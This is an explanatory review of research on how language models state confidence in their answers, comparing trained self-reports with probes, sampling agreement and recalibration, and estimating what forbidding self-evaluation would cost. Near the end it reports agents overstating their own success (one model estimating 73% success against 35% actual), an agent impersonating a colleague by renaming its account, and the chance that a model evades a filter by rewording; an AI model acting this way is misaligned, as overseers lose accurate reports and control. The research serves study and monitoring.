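A value that appears in one response in a thousand gets at most a thousandth of the maximum push, even if it is exactly right.

After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, its confidence stayed concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. AUROC reportedly did not improve during training, but the test results were more favourable. Average AUROC in mathematics was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 before training and 0.73 after RLVR.

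Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the right responses get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The researchers then use equal numbers of responses at every target value, so the model practises low confidence as often as high. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

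Starting RLCR from this model reduced average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 in mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on other subjects. Four other reinforcement-learning methods also improved on both measures. On the other subjects, fine-tuning alone cut ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

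*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds more self-evaluation instead. The model states its confidence in its reasoning, $r$, as well as in its answer, $q$, and training adds a penalty to the RLCR reward. For a right answer, the penalty is proportional to $(q-r)^2$, which discourages high confidence in an answer when the model distrusts the reasoning behind it. The penalty is proportional to $r^2$ if the answer is wrong.

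Compared with RLCR, the method reduced ECE outside mathematics from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, but AUROC stayed at 0.54. For Qwen3-8B, both measures improved, from 0.22 to 0.17 and from 0.66 to 0.69. The modified reward no longer makes honesty optimal. If both penalties have weight $\lambda$, the best report is

$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

which is always below $p$ for an uncertain answer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for instance, the model should give a 50% answer only 44%. This bias is not the main source of the improvement, because it disappears if either penalty is removed, and with only the penalty on wrong answers Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.15. But a model can avoid that penalty by always giving its reasoning zero confidence, and AUROC was 0.53. For this model, then, the extra self-evaluation lowered confidence without making it more discriminating.

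Lee and Lee also tested an external confidence estimator. It did well on the kind of question it was trained on and poorly on others, as Damani and colleagues also found. With Qwen3-8B, its AUROC in mathematics was 0.83, the same as RL-ARC's, but on other subjects it was 0.57, compared with 0.69 for RL-ARC.

### What the training changes inside a model

Calibration training might teach a model to assess itself, or only to report an assessment it already makes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue for the latter in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. Their reward is $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is equivalent to RLCR's. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The ECE of 0.383 may be too low, because the paper also reports an overconfidence gap of 0.523 before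 training. If this gap is average confidence minus accuracy on the same answers, ECE must be at least that large.

The researchers examined the model's internal state at the point where it writes its confidence. Before training, the late layers favoured high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, they favoured low numbers for many wrong answers, and the internal states lay along a smoother path from low to high confidence. The overall structure of the model's representations changed little, which fits the idea that training improved how the model reports an existing signal. But these measurements don't directly show that the signal existed before training. Testing that would require a probe that predicts correctness from the same model's activations before training, like those used by Damani and colleagues or in *Masked by Consensus*.

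Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. On one set of questions, a system that used the marker to decide when to look up documents caught 88.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 15.1% before training. This training changed the model's late layers much more than confidence training did. A designer who wants to avoid self-monitoring might therefore worry more about the marker than about a confidence score at the end, though a larger internal change doesn't necessarily mean the model is reflecting more.

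Training a model to state its confidence can also change how it reasons. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer a set of school maths problems ten times each. They then fine-tuned the models to state the share of correct answers to each problem as their confidence. The training signal covered only the stated confidence, not the reasoning or the answer.

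| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.506 → 0.813 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.496 → 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.496 → 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.599 → 0.603 |

After training, the Llama model began to check its work, with phrases such as "recalculate" and "let me double-check". GPT-4.1 found self-verification in 20% of the Llama model's GSM8K responses, up from less than 1.5%. Self-verification was most common when the model's confidence was low, and those responses were much longer. None of the training examples demonstrated checking. The behavior could have arisen because the same network weights produce the reasoning and the confidence, so adjusting them for one affects the other.

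This happened only when the labels were informative. With random labels, average length and accuracy on GSM8K fell back almost to their original levels. But ECE was still only about 0.11, roughly half its value before training, presumably because even random labels stop a model from always reporting high confidence.

Jang and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence before it reasoned, and got a similar calibration curve. They conclude that the model relies more on an internal sense of uncertainty than on the text it has written. But they compared only calibration, so confidence given after reasoning could still have been better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

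These results complicate version (a) of the restriction, which allows a stated confidence but no written self-evaluation, because a model trained only to state a number may start to check itself in writing. Much of that checking may be acceptable under the restriction, since repeating a calculation is object-level reasoning, but GPT-4.1's count doesn't separate recalculation from the model's comments on its own reliability.

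## How well confidence estimates without self-evaluation do

A designer can estimate confidence in each answer without asking the model to judge itself, by using the probabilities of the answer's words, the agreement between repeated runs or the network's internal activations. All three carry some information about correctness, and researchers have compared each with the model's stated confidence on the same answers.

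### Answer probabilities

The cheapest estimate is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. It takes one run and no labelled data, but the designer needs access to the model's probabilities. For an answer of $n$ tokens, a common choice is the geometric mean, which doesn't penalise long answers:

$$c = \Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid \text{all text before } w_k)\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

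OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model's probabilities were well calibrated and the tuned model's were less so. The prompt also matters, because an answer's probability depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five instruct models' answers to four sets of questions and changed only the text before the answers. After a bare question, the answers had an average probability of 0.149, and the AUROC of answer probability was 0.568. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a short guess and a probability, the average probability was 0.732 and the AUROC was 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so answer probability did worse than stated confidence with the bare question and better with the original prompt.

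Most of this difference came from the instruction to give a short guess, presumably because a reply to a question without it can begin in many ways. With only that instruction, answer probability still ranked the answers slightly better than stated confidence did. A designer can therefore use answer probability without prompting the model to evaluate itself.

None of these models reasoned before answering. A long chain-of-thought pushes answer probabilities towards 1 (the commitment effect). *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on factual questions. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answer probabilities had an ECE of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.636. Its stated confidence was better on both measures, with an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.825. Answer probabilities do not always rank answers worse after reasoning,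 however. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, they ranked HotpotQA answers about as well as RLCR did.

### What recalibration can repair

Anyone with enough labelled answers can correct an overconfident score. One collects answers whose correctness is known, fits a curve from the model's confidence to the observed share of right answers, and applies the curve to new confidences. Platt scaling uses a curve with two parameters:

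$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a z + b)}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \quad a > 0$$

This curve is strictly increasing, so $f(p_i) > f(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i > p_j$. AUROC stays the same because the curve preserves the order of confidences between every right and wrong answer. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, fits a non-decreasing step function, whose flat steps can turn nearby confidences into ties. These ties may shift AUROC slightly.

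Xi and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve on TriviaQA. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of Qwen's stated confidence on new TriviaQA questions from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other sets of factual questions, the same curve reduced average ECE only from 0.542 to 0.274. Qwen was right 73% of the time on TriviaQA and 26% on the others, so a stated confidence of 90% no longer corresponded to the same accuracy as on TriviaQA.

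Even when recalibration works, it can't make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it reduced the ECE of Ministral's stated confidence from 0.247 to 0.020, about the same as the 0.023 from reading the model's internal activations. Yet the recalibrated confidence had a worse Brier score, 0.188 compared with 0.105 for the internal reading. Because both have little calibration error, almost all of the difference must come from how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

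### Agreement between runs

A designer can run the model several times with some randomness, take the most common answer and use its share of the runs as the confidence, instead of using the answer probability after one chain. This approximates the sum over chains. It needs no labelled data or access to probabilities or activations, but a reasoning model must generate another full chain-of-thought for each run.

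Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, uses the whole spread of answers. It first groups answers with the same meaning, so "New York City" and "NYC" count as one. If group $g$ contains a share $s_g$ of the runs, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g s_g \ln s_g$$

Suppose six of ten runs give A, so simple agreement is 60%. The entropy is 0.90 if three of the others give B and one gives C, but 1.23 if the other four give four different answers. Entropy is zero when all the runs agree, and it isn't a probability, so a designer would need labelled answers to convert it into one.

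*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested simple agreement on three open reasoning models across 17 tasks. It measured AUROC but not calibration.

| Method | Runs | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
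| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two runs, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, which helps explain why it performed poorly. With eight, it ranked answers better than the stated confidence from a single run. It was slightly worse than the average of eight stated confidences overall, but better on four of the 17 tasks, including law and the AIME competition problems. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, so stated confidence contains information that agreement misses. At eight runs, leaving stated confidence out of the combination lowered AUROC by 0.090 in mathematics, 0.065 in other sciences and 0.057 in the humanities.

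Removing written self-evaluation would not cause all of that loss. The prompt in these experiments encouraged the models to reflect on their certainty, but in a separate comparison, simply asking for a number gave a higher AUROC in mathematics and other sciences and a slightly lower one in the humanities.

Long reasoning also seems to make agreement less informative. When Del and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the same total number of tokens, agreement among many short runs separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among a few long runs. The model may already choose between several candidate answers within one long run, and if it chooses the same answer for the same reasons in later runs, their agreement adds little. In a particularly bad case, agreement among eight runs of Qwen3-30B had an AUROC of only 0.597 on GSM8K's school maths problems.

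### Reading the hidden states

A probe predicts correctness from a hidden state, the long list of numbers that a network computes at every token. To build one, a designer runs the model on questions with known answers, records the hidden state $h$ at a chosen position, and fits weights $w$ and $b$ in

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The model does not change. Each new question takes one run and almost no extra computation, but the designer needs access to the model's activations and many labelled answers.

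In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes on six reasoning models to predict whether each intermediate answer in a reasoning trace was right. On competition problems, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.9. The paper reports that all the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 and an ECE below 0.1 on questions like those they were trained on, but its own tables include an AUROC of 0.67 and ECEs of up to 0.14. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the MATH dataset had an ECE of 0.03 on MATH and 0.04 on GSM8K, but 0.28 on the harder AIME problems. Its AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.76, so its ranking of answers worsened less than its calibration.

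The probes by Xi and colleagues transferred better, though only between sets of factual questions. They were trained on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and read the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. On EntityQuestions, which the probe had never seen, using the probe instead of Qwen's stated confidence lowered ECE from 0.529 to 0.014 and raised AUROC from 0.812 to 0.913. On SimpleQA, the probe's ECE was 0.075, which is large relative to Qwen's accuracy of 6.6%. If the probe was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 14%, more than twice the accuracy.

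These probes mostly detect which questions a model can answer. Among answers to the same question, their AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as choosing the most common one. The probe also missed consistent errors. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, the probe's confidence was still 0.67.

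A probe may also rely on clues that have little to do with the model's assessment of its answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of the trace, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict correctness, so a probe could score well by detecting only these. Its confidence estimates could still be useful, but this possibility weakens the inference that the model knows when it is right.

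It is also unclear whether reasoning training strengthens the internal signal. Zhang and colleagues found a much stronger signal in a distilled reasoning model than in its instruct counterpart on maths problems. But *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that probes did worse on models trained with only distillation-style methods or only reinforcement learning than on their non-reasoning versions, and better on models trained with both. Those probes used the hidden state at the end of the question, before any reasoning. Training may therefore have strengthened the signal available from a model's own solution without strengthening the signal available from the question alone.

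### A trained readout in place of a spoken number

CREDO, a method by Fan and colleagues, reads confidence from two special tokens instead of a written number, so it can express many more values. On mathematics, it produced 372 different values, compared with 15 for a model trained with RLCR.

A written confidence number leaves out information in the model's probabilities. If a model is 60% likely to write 0.9 and 40% likely to write 0.7, it will print only one of them, but the weighted average is 0.82. Fan and colleagues applied this kind of averaging to a model trained only for correctness. In mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864 with no further training, while ECE hardly changed (0.199 to 0.192).

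If $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the scores the network gives to CREDO's high-confidence and low-confidence tokens, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

Because $c$ varies smoothly with the network's weights, training can adjust it directly towards the observed outcome, without needing the model to sample a good number first. Replacing this direct training with a reward alone, while keeping the two tokens, raised ECE in mathematics from 0.094 to 0.262.

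However, CREDO still involves self-evaluation. Its prompt asks for a written analysis and instructs the model to choose the high token if its answer is more likely right than wrong, so the model judges its own answer, as in P(True). As in mathematics, removing the analysis barely affected calibration in programming, where AUROC was 0.868 without it and 0.869 with it. Removing it would satisfy version (a) of the restriction but not version (b).

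An alternative closer to version (b) also did fairly well. The researchers trained a model for correctness alone and fitted a separate output to predict whether each answer was right. In mathematics, this method's ECE was 0.106 and its AUROC was 0.902, compared with 0.094 and 0.933 for CREDO. The ECE gap was wider in programming (0.125 against 0.052). Each figure comes from a single training run.

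### Is a readable signal already self-monitoring?

Even if a probe can estimate from a model's hidden states how likely an answer is to be right, the model isn't necessarily monitoring itself, because a system can contain information it doesn't use. A hidden state could reflect an unfamiliar name or a messy calculation without the network using either as a sign of its own unreliability.

The behavior of reasoning models gives some support to this view. Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough in an intermediate answer, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. The models had kept reasoning after reaching answers that were probably right, judging by their own activations. This shows that they used the signal inefficiently, not that they ignored it. A stronger test would be to alter the signal inside the network and see whether the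 model then hedges more or rechecks its work. If it does, the signal helps control the model's reasoning, and it would be much more reasonable to call it self-monitoring.

For a designer worried about consciousness, it matters whether a method reads an existing signal or builds one. A probe on a finished model adds nothing to the model, and not using the probe would not remove whatever it reads. But if the probe's score is used to decide when the reasoning stops, the probe becomes part of the monitoring, as any external calibrator would. CREDO goes further by training the signal into the network and using the gap between confidence and outcome to choose which attempts the model should learn most from.

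### Conformal prediction

Some users need a range or set of answers that contains the truth a known share of the time. Conformal prediction can provide this by measuring how far off a model's answers were on questions with known answers.

The procedure used by Hobor and colleagues starts with a model's estimate and its stated range. For each calibration question, one divides the distance between the estimate and the truth by the width of the range. If a model estimates 40% with a range of 38% to 42% and the truth is 46%, the score is 6/4 = 1.5. Suppose nine calibration questions give these scores, in order:

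0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0, 3.6

For coverage of $1-\alpha$ with $n$ calibration questions, the rule takes the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 80% coverage, that is position ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the score is 2.0. If the model then estimates 30% with a range of 28% to 32%, whose width is 4 points, the corrected range extends 2.0 × 4 = 8 points on each side, from 22% to 38%.

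The rule works if the new question comes from the same source as the other nine. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest. In those cases, the corrected range contains the truth.

The guarantee is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so 80% coverage could mean 95% on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, if there were equally many of each. The guarantee also fails if future questions differ systematically from the calibration set. Higher coverage requires more data. At 95%, the rule requires at least 19 calibration questions, and with 30 it selects the largest score, so a single bad miss can widen every range.

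Conformal prediction does not make the underlying signal more informative. If a model's ranges are equally wide for good and bad estimates, the corrected ranges will be too. The range the model states is also a self-report, which version (b) forbids, but a designer could use the spread of estimates across repeated runs instead. For questions with a few possible answers, conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a range, and the set is larger when the answers have similar scores.

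### Comparisons on the same answers

In the next table, arrows go from the model's stated confidence to the alternative. All the reasoning models used object-level reasoning before answering, while the instruct models used none.

| Models | Questions | Alternative | ECE | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | TriviaQA | Answer probability | 0.178 → 0.251 | 0.825 → 0.636 | Xi and colleagues |
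| Reasoning | Three other factual sets | Answer probability | 0.542 → 0.695 | 0.715 → 0.586 | Xi and colleagues |
| Reasoning | EntityQuestions | Probe | 0.529 → 0.014 | 0.812 → 0.913 | Xi and colleagues |
| Reasoning | NQ-open (factual) | Probe | 0.436 → 0.078 | 0.705 → 0.826 | Xi and colleagues |
| Reasoning | MMLU-Pro | Probe | 0.127 → 0.089 | 0.697 → 0.828 | Xi and colleagues |
| Reasoning | Mathematics | Agreement, eight runs | – | 0.814 → 0.794 | Del and colleagues |
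| Reasoning | Humanities | Agreement, eight runs | – | 0.726 → 0.713 | Del and colleagues |
| Instruct | Four sets | Answer probability, original prompt | 0.433 → 0.308 | 0.702 → 0.757 | Kim and Kang |
| Instruct | Four sets | Answer probability, bare question | 0.433 → 0.309 | 0.702 → 0.568 | Kim and Kang |

The figures from Xi and colleagues are all for Qwen3-14B. The probe used labelled data, while the model's stated confidence did not. Recalibrating the stated confidence with the same kind of data does not close the gap, since its average ECE on the three unfamiliar factual sets was 0.274 after recalibration, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. The comparison on NQ-open is rougher than the others because the stated-confidence scores leave out the 28% of responses in which the model gave no usable number.

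After reasoning, a probe is the strongest alternative on factual questions, and answer probability is a poor one. Without reasoning, answer probability can do about as well as stated confidence if the prompt asks for a short answer. The two halves of the table come from different models and questions, so they don't show how much worse confidence estimates get without reasoning.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from models that predict world events. Some of the researchers work for the company that built the main forecasting model. Probes on the models' reasoning were much better calibrated than the confidence the models stated. When the researchers forced a model to answer before reasoning, its answer and confidence were largely the same as those it gave after reasoning. Letting the model reason at length only when its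 immediate answers were spread out saved 30–47% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. But the prompts included news articles about each question, so much of the evidence was available before any reasoning. The results may not carry over to mathematics, where a model usually has to work through the problem to reach an answer.

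## What avoiding self-evaluation would cost a designer

How much a designer loses by restricting self-evaluation depends on what the restriction forbids. Removing R1-Distill's final self-assessment lowered its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.782 to 0.763, and without any reasoning it was 0.689. Scores such as AUROC give only a rough sense of the loss, because a designer would want to know how many more mistakes reach the user.

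### From AUROC to errors

Suppose a model gets 280 of 1,000 questions wrong, which is close to R1-Distill's error rate on TriviaQA. The designer shows users only the answers above a confidence threshold, set so that 80% of the right answers (576 of 720) get through. AUROC alone doesn't determine how many wrong answers also get through, because that depends on how confidence is distributed.

The simplest assumption is that confidence follows a normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones, with equal spread. Take that spread (the standard deviation) as the unit, and let $d$ be the distance between the two averages. The difference in confidence between a random right answer and a random wrong one then has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

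$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. A threshold that keeps 80% of the right answers lies 0.842 below their average, so the share of wrong answers above it is

$$\Phi(0.842 - d)$$

For an AUROC of 0.782, $\Phi^{-1}(0.782)$ is 0.779 and $d$ is 1.10. The share of wrong answers that get through is $\Phi(-0.26)$, or 39.7%, and 39.7% of 280 is 111.

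| R1-Distill's reasoning | AUROC | $d$ | Wrong answers let through | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.782 | 1.10 | 39.7% | 111 |
| No final self-assessment | 0.763 | 1.01 | 43.2% | 121 |
| None | 0.689 | 0.70 | 55.7% | 156 |

On these assumptions, the self-assessment stops ten errors per 1,000 questions and the reasoning as a whole stops 45. Withholding a random fifth of the answers would let through 224 errors.

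A normal distribution describes R1-Distill's confidence poorly, because the model had to choose among ten categories and used only a few of them often. If it used just two levels and gave the higher one to 80% of its right answers, the share of wrong answers let through would be 1.8 − 2 × AUROC, and the three counts would be 66, 77 and 118. If confidence were normal but spread one and a half times as widely for wrong answers as for right ones, the counts would be 99, 107 and 136. The counts depend heavily on the assumptions, but removing the self-assessment still adds between 8 and 11 errors, and removing all reasoning adds between 37 and 52.

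This holds only if every row has the same kind of distribution, and deleting text can change the distribution. Without phrases of doubt, R1-Distill used two levels almost exclusively and had an AUROC of 0.837. For that AUROC, the two-level formula gives 35 errors, while the normal assumption gives 82.

AUROC also varies by chance between samples of questions, by about 0.02. That difference corresponds to about ten errors, as many as the self-assessment stops.

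### Version (a): no written self-evaluation

The loss was larger on NonambigQA, where R1-Distill got about half the questions wrong. The same calculation, using the model's actual accuracy there, gives 233 errors with the complete trace and 258 without the self-assessment.

Damani and colleagues' RLCR-trained model kept most of its calibration gain when they told it to skip its written analysis. Its outputs were also 55% shorter on HotpotQA and 40% shorter elsewhere, and the researchers recommend this variant when efficiency matters most. These results come from models that had already learned to write self-evaluations. A designer with labelled answers could repair some of the lost calibration.

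### Version (b): no self-report

Under version (b), the number has to come from outside the model. The next table applies the normal calculation, again with 280 wrong answers in 1,000, to RLCR and to the separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained on another model's solutions. Most of the AUROCs are averages over several datasets, so the error counts serve only to put the differences on a common scale.

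| Training questions | Test questions | AUROC: self-report | AUROC: classifier | Errors: self-report | Errors: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.66 | 156 | 169 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.68 | 0.58 | 160 | 199 |
| Maths | Maths | 0.67 | 0.78 | 164 | 112 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 0.60 | 0.55 | 192 | 209 |

On familiar questions, the classifier let through 13 more errors than RLCR in one case and 52 fewer in the other. RLCR matched the classifier in mathematics after learning from example analyses. On unfamiliar questions, the classifier let through more errors than RLCR in both cases, by 39 and 17.

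However, most designers don't use a model trained to report calibrated confidence. An outside estimate can be clearly better than the stated confidence of an ordinary reasoning model. On EntityQuestions, the probe that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA raised AUROC from 0.812 to 0.913, which would cut the errors from 95 to 39. For factual questions like these, version (b) would not reduce reliability.

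Avoiding self-evaluation would still take money and effort. Damani and colleagues call their classifier expensive because it requires training and running two large models. A probe requires labelled answers and access to the network's activations, and measuring agreement between answers requires several full runs per question.

The designer would also lose some uses of self-reported confidence. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote or weighting votes by the probability of the text. An outside estimate could supply the weights instead, but those weights would probably be worse on unfamiliar questions. Strictly applied, version (b) would also stop the model from saying "I don't know", since that is a report about itself.

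### Version (c): no extended reasoning

Version (c) would show users more than 45 extra errors, because a model without reasoning also gets more questions wrong. R1-Distill's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 72.7% to 69.7% without reasoning. With those accuracies, users see 169 wrong answers instead of 109, and 558 right answers instead of 582. On NonambigQA, they see 359 wrong answers instead of 233, which is about half of the answers they see.

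These estimates use the confidence R1-Distill stated without reasoning, which version (c) doesn't allow. A probe might do better, and answer probabilities could do better or worse depending on the prompt.

In mathematics, no confidence estimate could make up for the lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-Instruct, which reasons only briefly, solved 10% of AIME competition problems, compared with 66% for R1-Distill. Part of that gap comes from training, but a model that can't work through a competition problem will rarely solve it. The designer would give up the most with version (c), which also has the least support from higher-order theories.

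### Agents that have to notice their own mistakes

The estimates so far are for a model that answers a question once. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. As *AgentRewind* (2026) points out, even a small risk at each step adds up over a long task. With an independent 1% chance of a serious error at each step, an agent would complete 100 steps without a serious error only 37% of the time. If it corrected half of its errors, it would finish with no uncorrected errors 61% of the time.

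It is realistic to assume that an agent corrects about half of its own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop software. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. They completed 60.0% of tasks in which they corrected every error and 20.6% of those in which they corrected none. Easier tasks probably explain part of that gap, since their errors are likely to be easier to fix.

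Many of these corrections may not need self-evaluation. In one example, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the form, and noticed the mistake at the next step. "The airport is in the address bar" describes the screen, so version (a) would allow it. In 172 of the 725 corrections, the agent never visibly recognised the error. For instance, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages may choose one and move on.

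Mistakes that leave no obvious sign are harder to catch. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, sabotaged one tool result in each of many test runs. Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs without a fault. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than instruct models from the same families, but they changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often. A prompt to check every tool result did not improve detection in the one pair of models tested with it.

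Those faults came from the tools. Agents seem even worse at catching their own mistakes, according to ReflecTool-Bench, a benchmark that *ReflectPO* (2026) cites.

Failed runs often contain evidence of the mistake that an agent could have acted on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. In 72% of the paper's 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents do catch their mistakes. The percentages also depend on labelling done by a language model.

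Direct questions about success don't get reliable answers either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks and asked fresh copies of the same models to estimate the chance of success. After seeing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success at 73% on average, but the actual rate was 35%. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate during the work fell from 58% at the one-quarter mark to 17% at the three-quarter mark. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop was of little use for deciding when to stop.

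Asking GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but its confidence fell equally for good and bad work. A simple recalibration of the original estimates lowered ECE to 0.01. The original AUROC was only 0.58, so the recalibrated estimates must have been nearly the same for every task, like Model A's in the first section. For Claude and Gemini, the request lowered confidence more on failed work, which suggests real criticism, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The request also raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is somewhat more favourable to self-report, because its agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking, though also too high.

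Version (b) allows outside checks, which seem at least as good as self-evaluation. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) fitted a simple statistical model to the token probabilities from whole agent runs. On GPQA's science questions, the model had an AUROC of 0.706 and an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.593 and 0.454 for the agents' stated confidence. The method needs access to token probabilities and runs with known outcomes, though a few hundred runs may be enough. Its main estimate comes after the run has ended, too late to change the outcome.

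Based on past runs, Wang and colleagues judge that an independent model reading the unused evidence during a run would be among the controls able to reach most of the failures they studied. They did not test such a monitor. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, when an agent makes an error, whether the agent will correct it. The system identified 59% to 75% of the errors that agents would leave uncorrected, depending on the agent, but they did not test whether stepping in at those moments helps.

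Today's agents judge their own progress so poorly that a designer might lose little by forbidding it. That could change as agents improve. AgentRewind lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it decides that it is unlikely to get any further, and the paper reports higher success rates on long tasks. An outside monitor could make the same decision, but it would have to follow the whole run.

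### Whether a designer can carry it out

The restriction may be hard to enforce even in its mildest form, version (a), which allows a designer to train a model to state an accurate number. Jang and colleagues found that such training can lead to written self-checking. A penalty that keeps the reasoning close to the original model's might prevent this. Jang and colleagues tried such a penalty, but they measured its effect on accuracy and calibration, not on self-checking.

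A designer could instead filter reflective sentences out of the training data or penalise the model for writing them. The filter would have to separate doubts about the question from the model's doubts about itself, and many sentences fall in between. A penalty might also teach the model to express the same doubt in words the filter doesn't catch.

The more serious difficulty is that the model may still monitor itself after the words are deleted. If the information that probes read from a model's activations amounts to self-monitoring, none of the three versions removes it. Even version (c) only stops the model from writing its reasoning down. To remove the information, a designer would have to find every internal signal that tracks reliability and erase it without damaging the model's answers. Some of those signals probably also reflect how hard the question is, and the model needs that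 information to adjust how much work it does.

The restriction is therefore easiest to apply to written text, which matters least to higher-order theories.

### Whether the price is worth paying

Someone who worries about the welfare of AI systems could reply that a cheap precaution doesn't need strong evidence. Let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which the restriction lowers the probability of creating a system that suffers, $H$ the harm if that happens, and $C$ the cost of the restriction. The precaution is worth taking if

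$$\Delta p \times H > C$$

If developers run millions of copies of a model, $H$ could be enormous, so even a tiny $\Delta p$ might justify ten extra errors per 1,000 trivia questions. Where a probe does better than the model's own report, there may be no loss of reliability. The advocate could also drop the rule where errors are dangerous, as in medicine.

The weak point in this argument is $\Delta p$. If the monitoring continues inside the network after the written reflection is removed, $\Delta p$ may be close to zero, however small $C$ is. It could be negative if Metzinger is right that a system's insight into its own workings can protect it from suffering. $C$ also grows with use. Ten extra errors per 1,000 questions are 10,000 per million, and some of the people who rely on those answers will be worse off.

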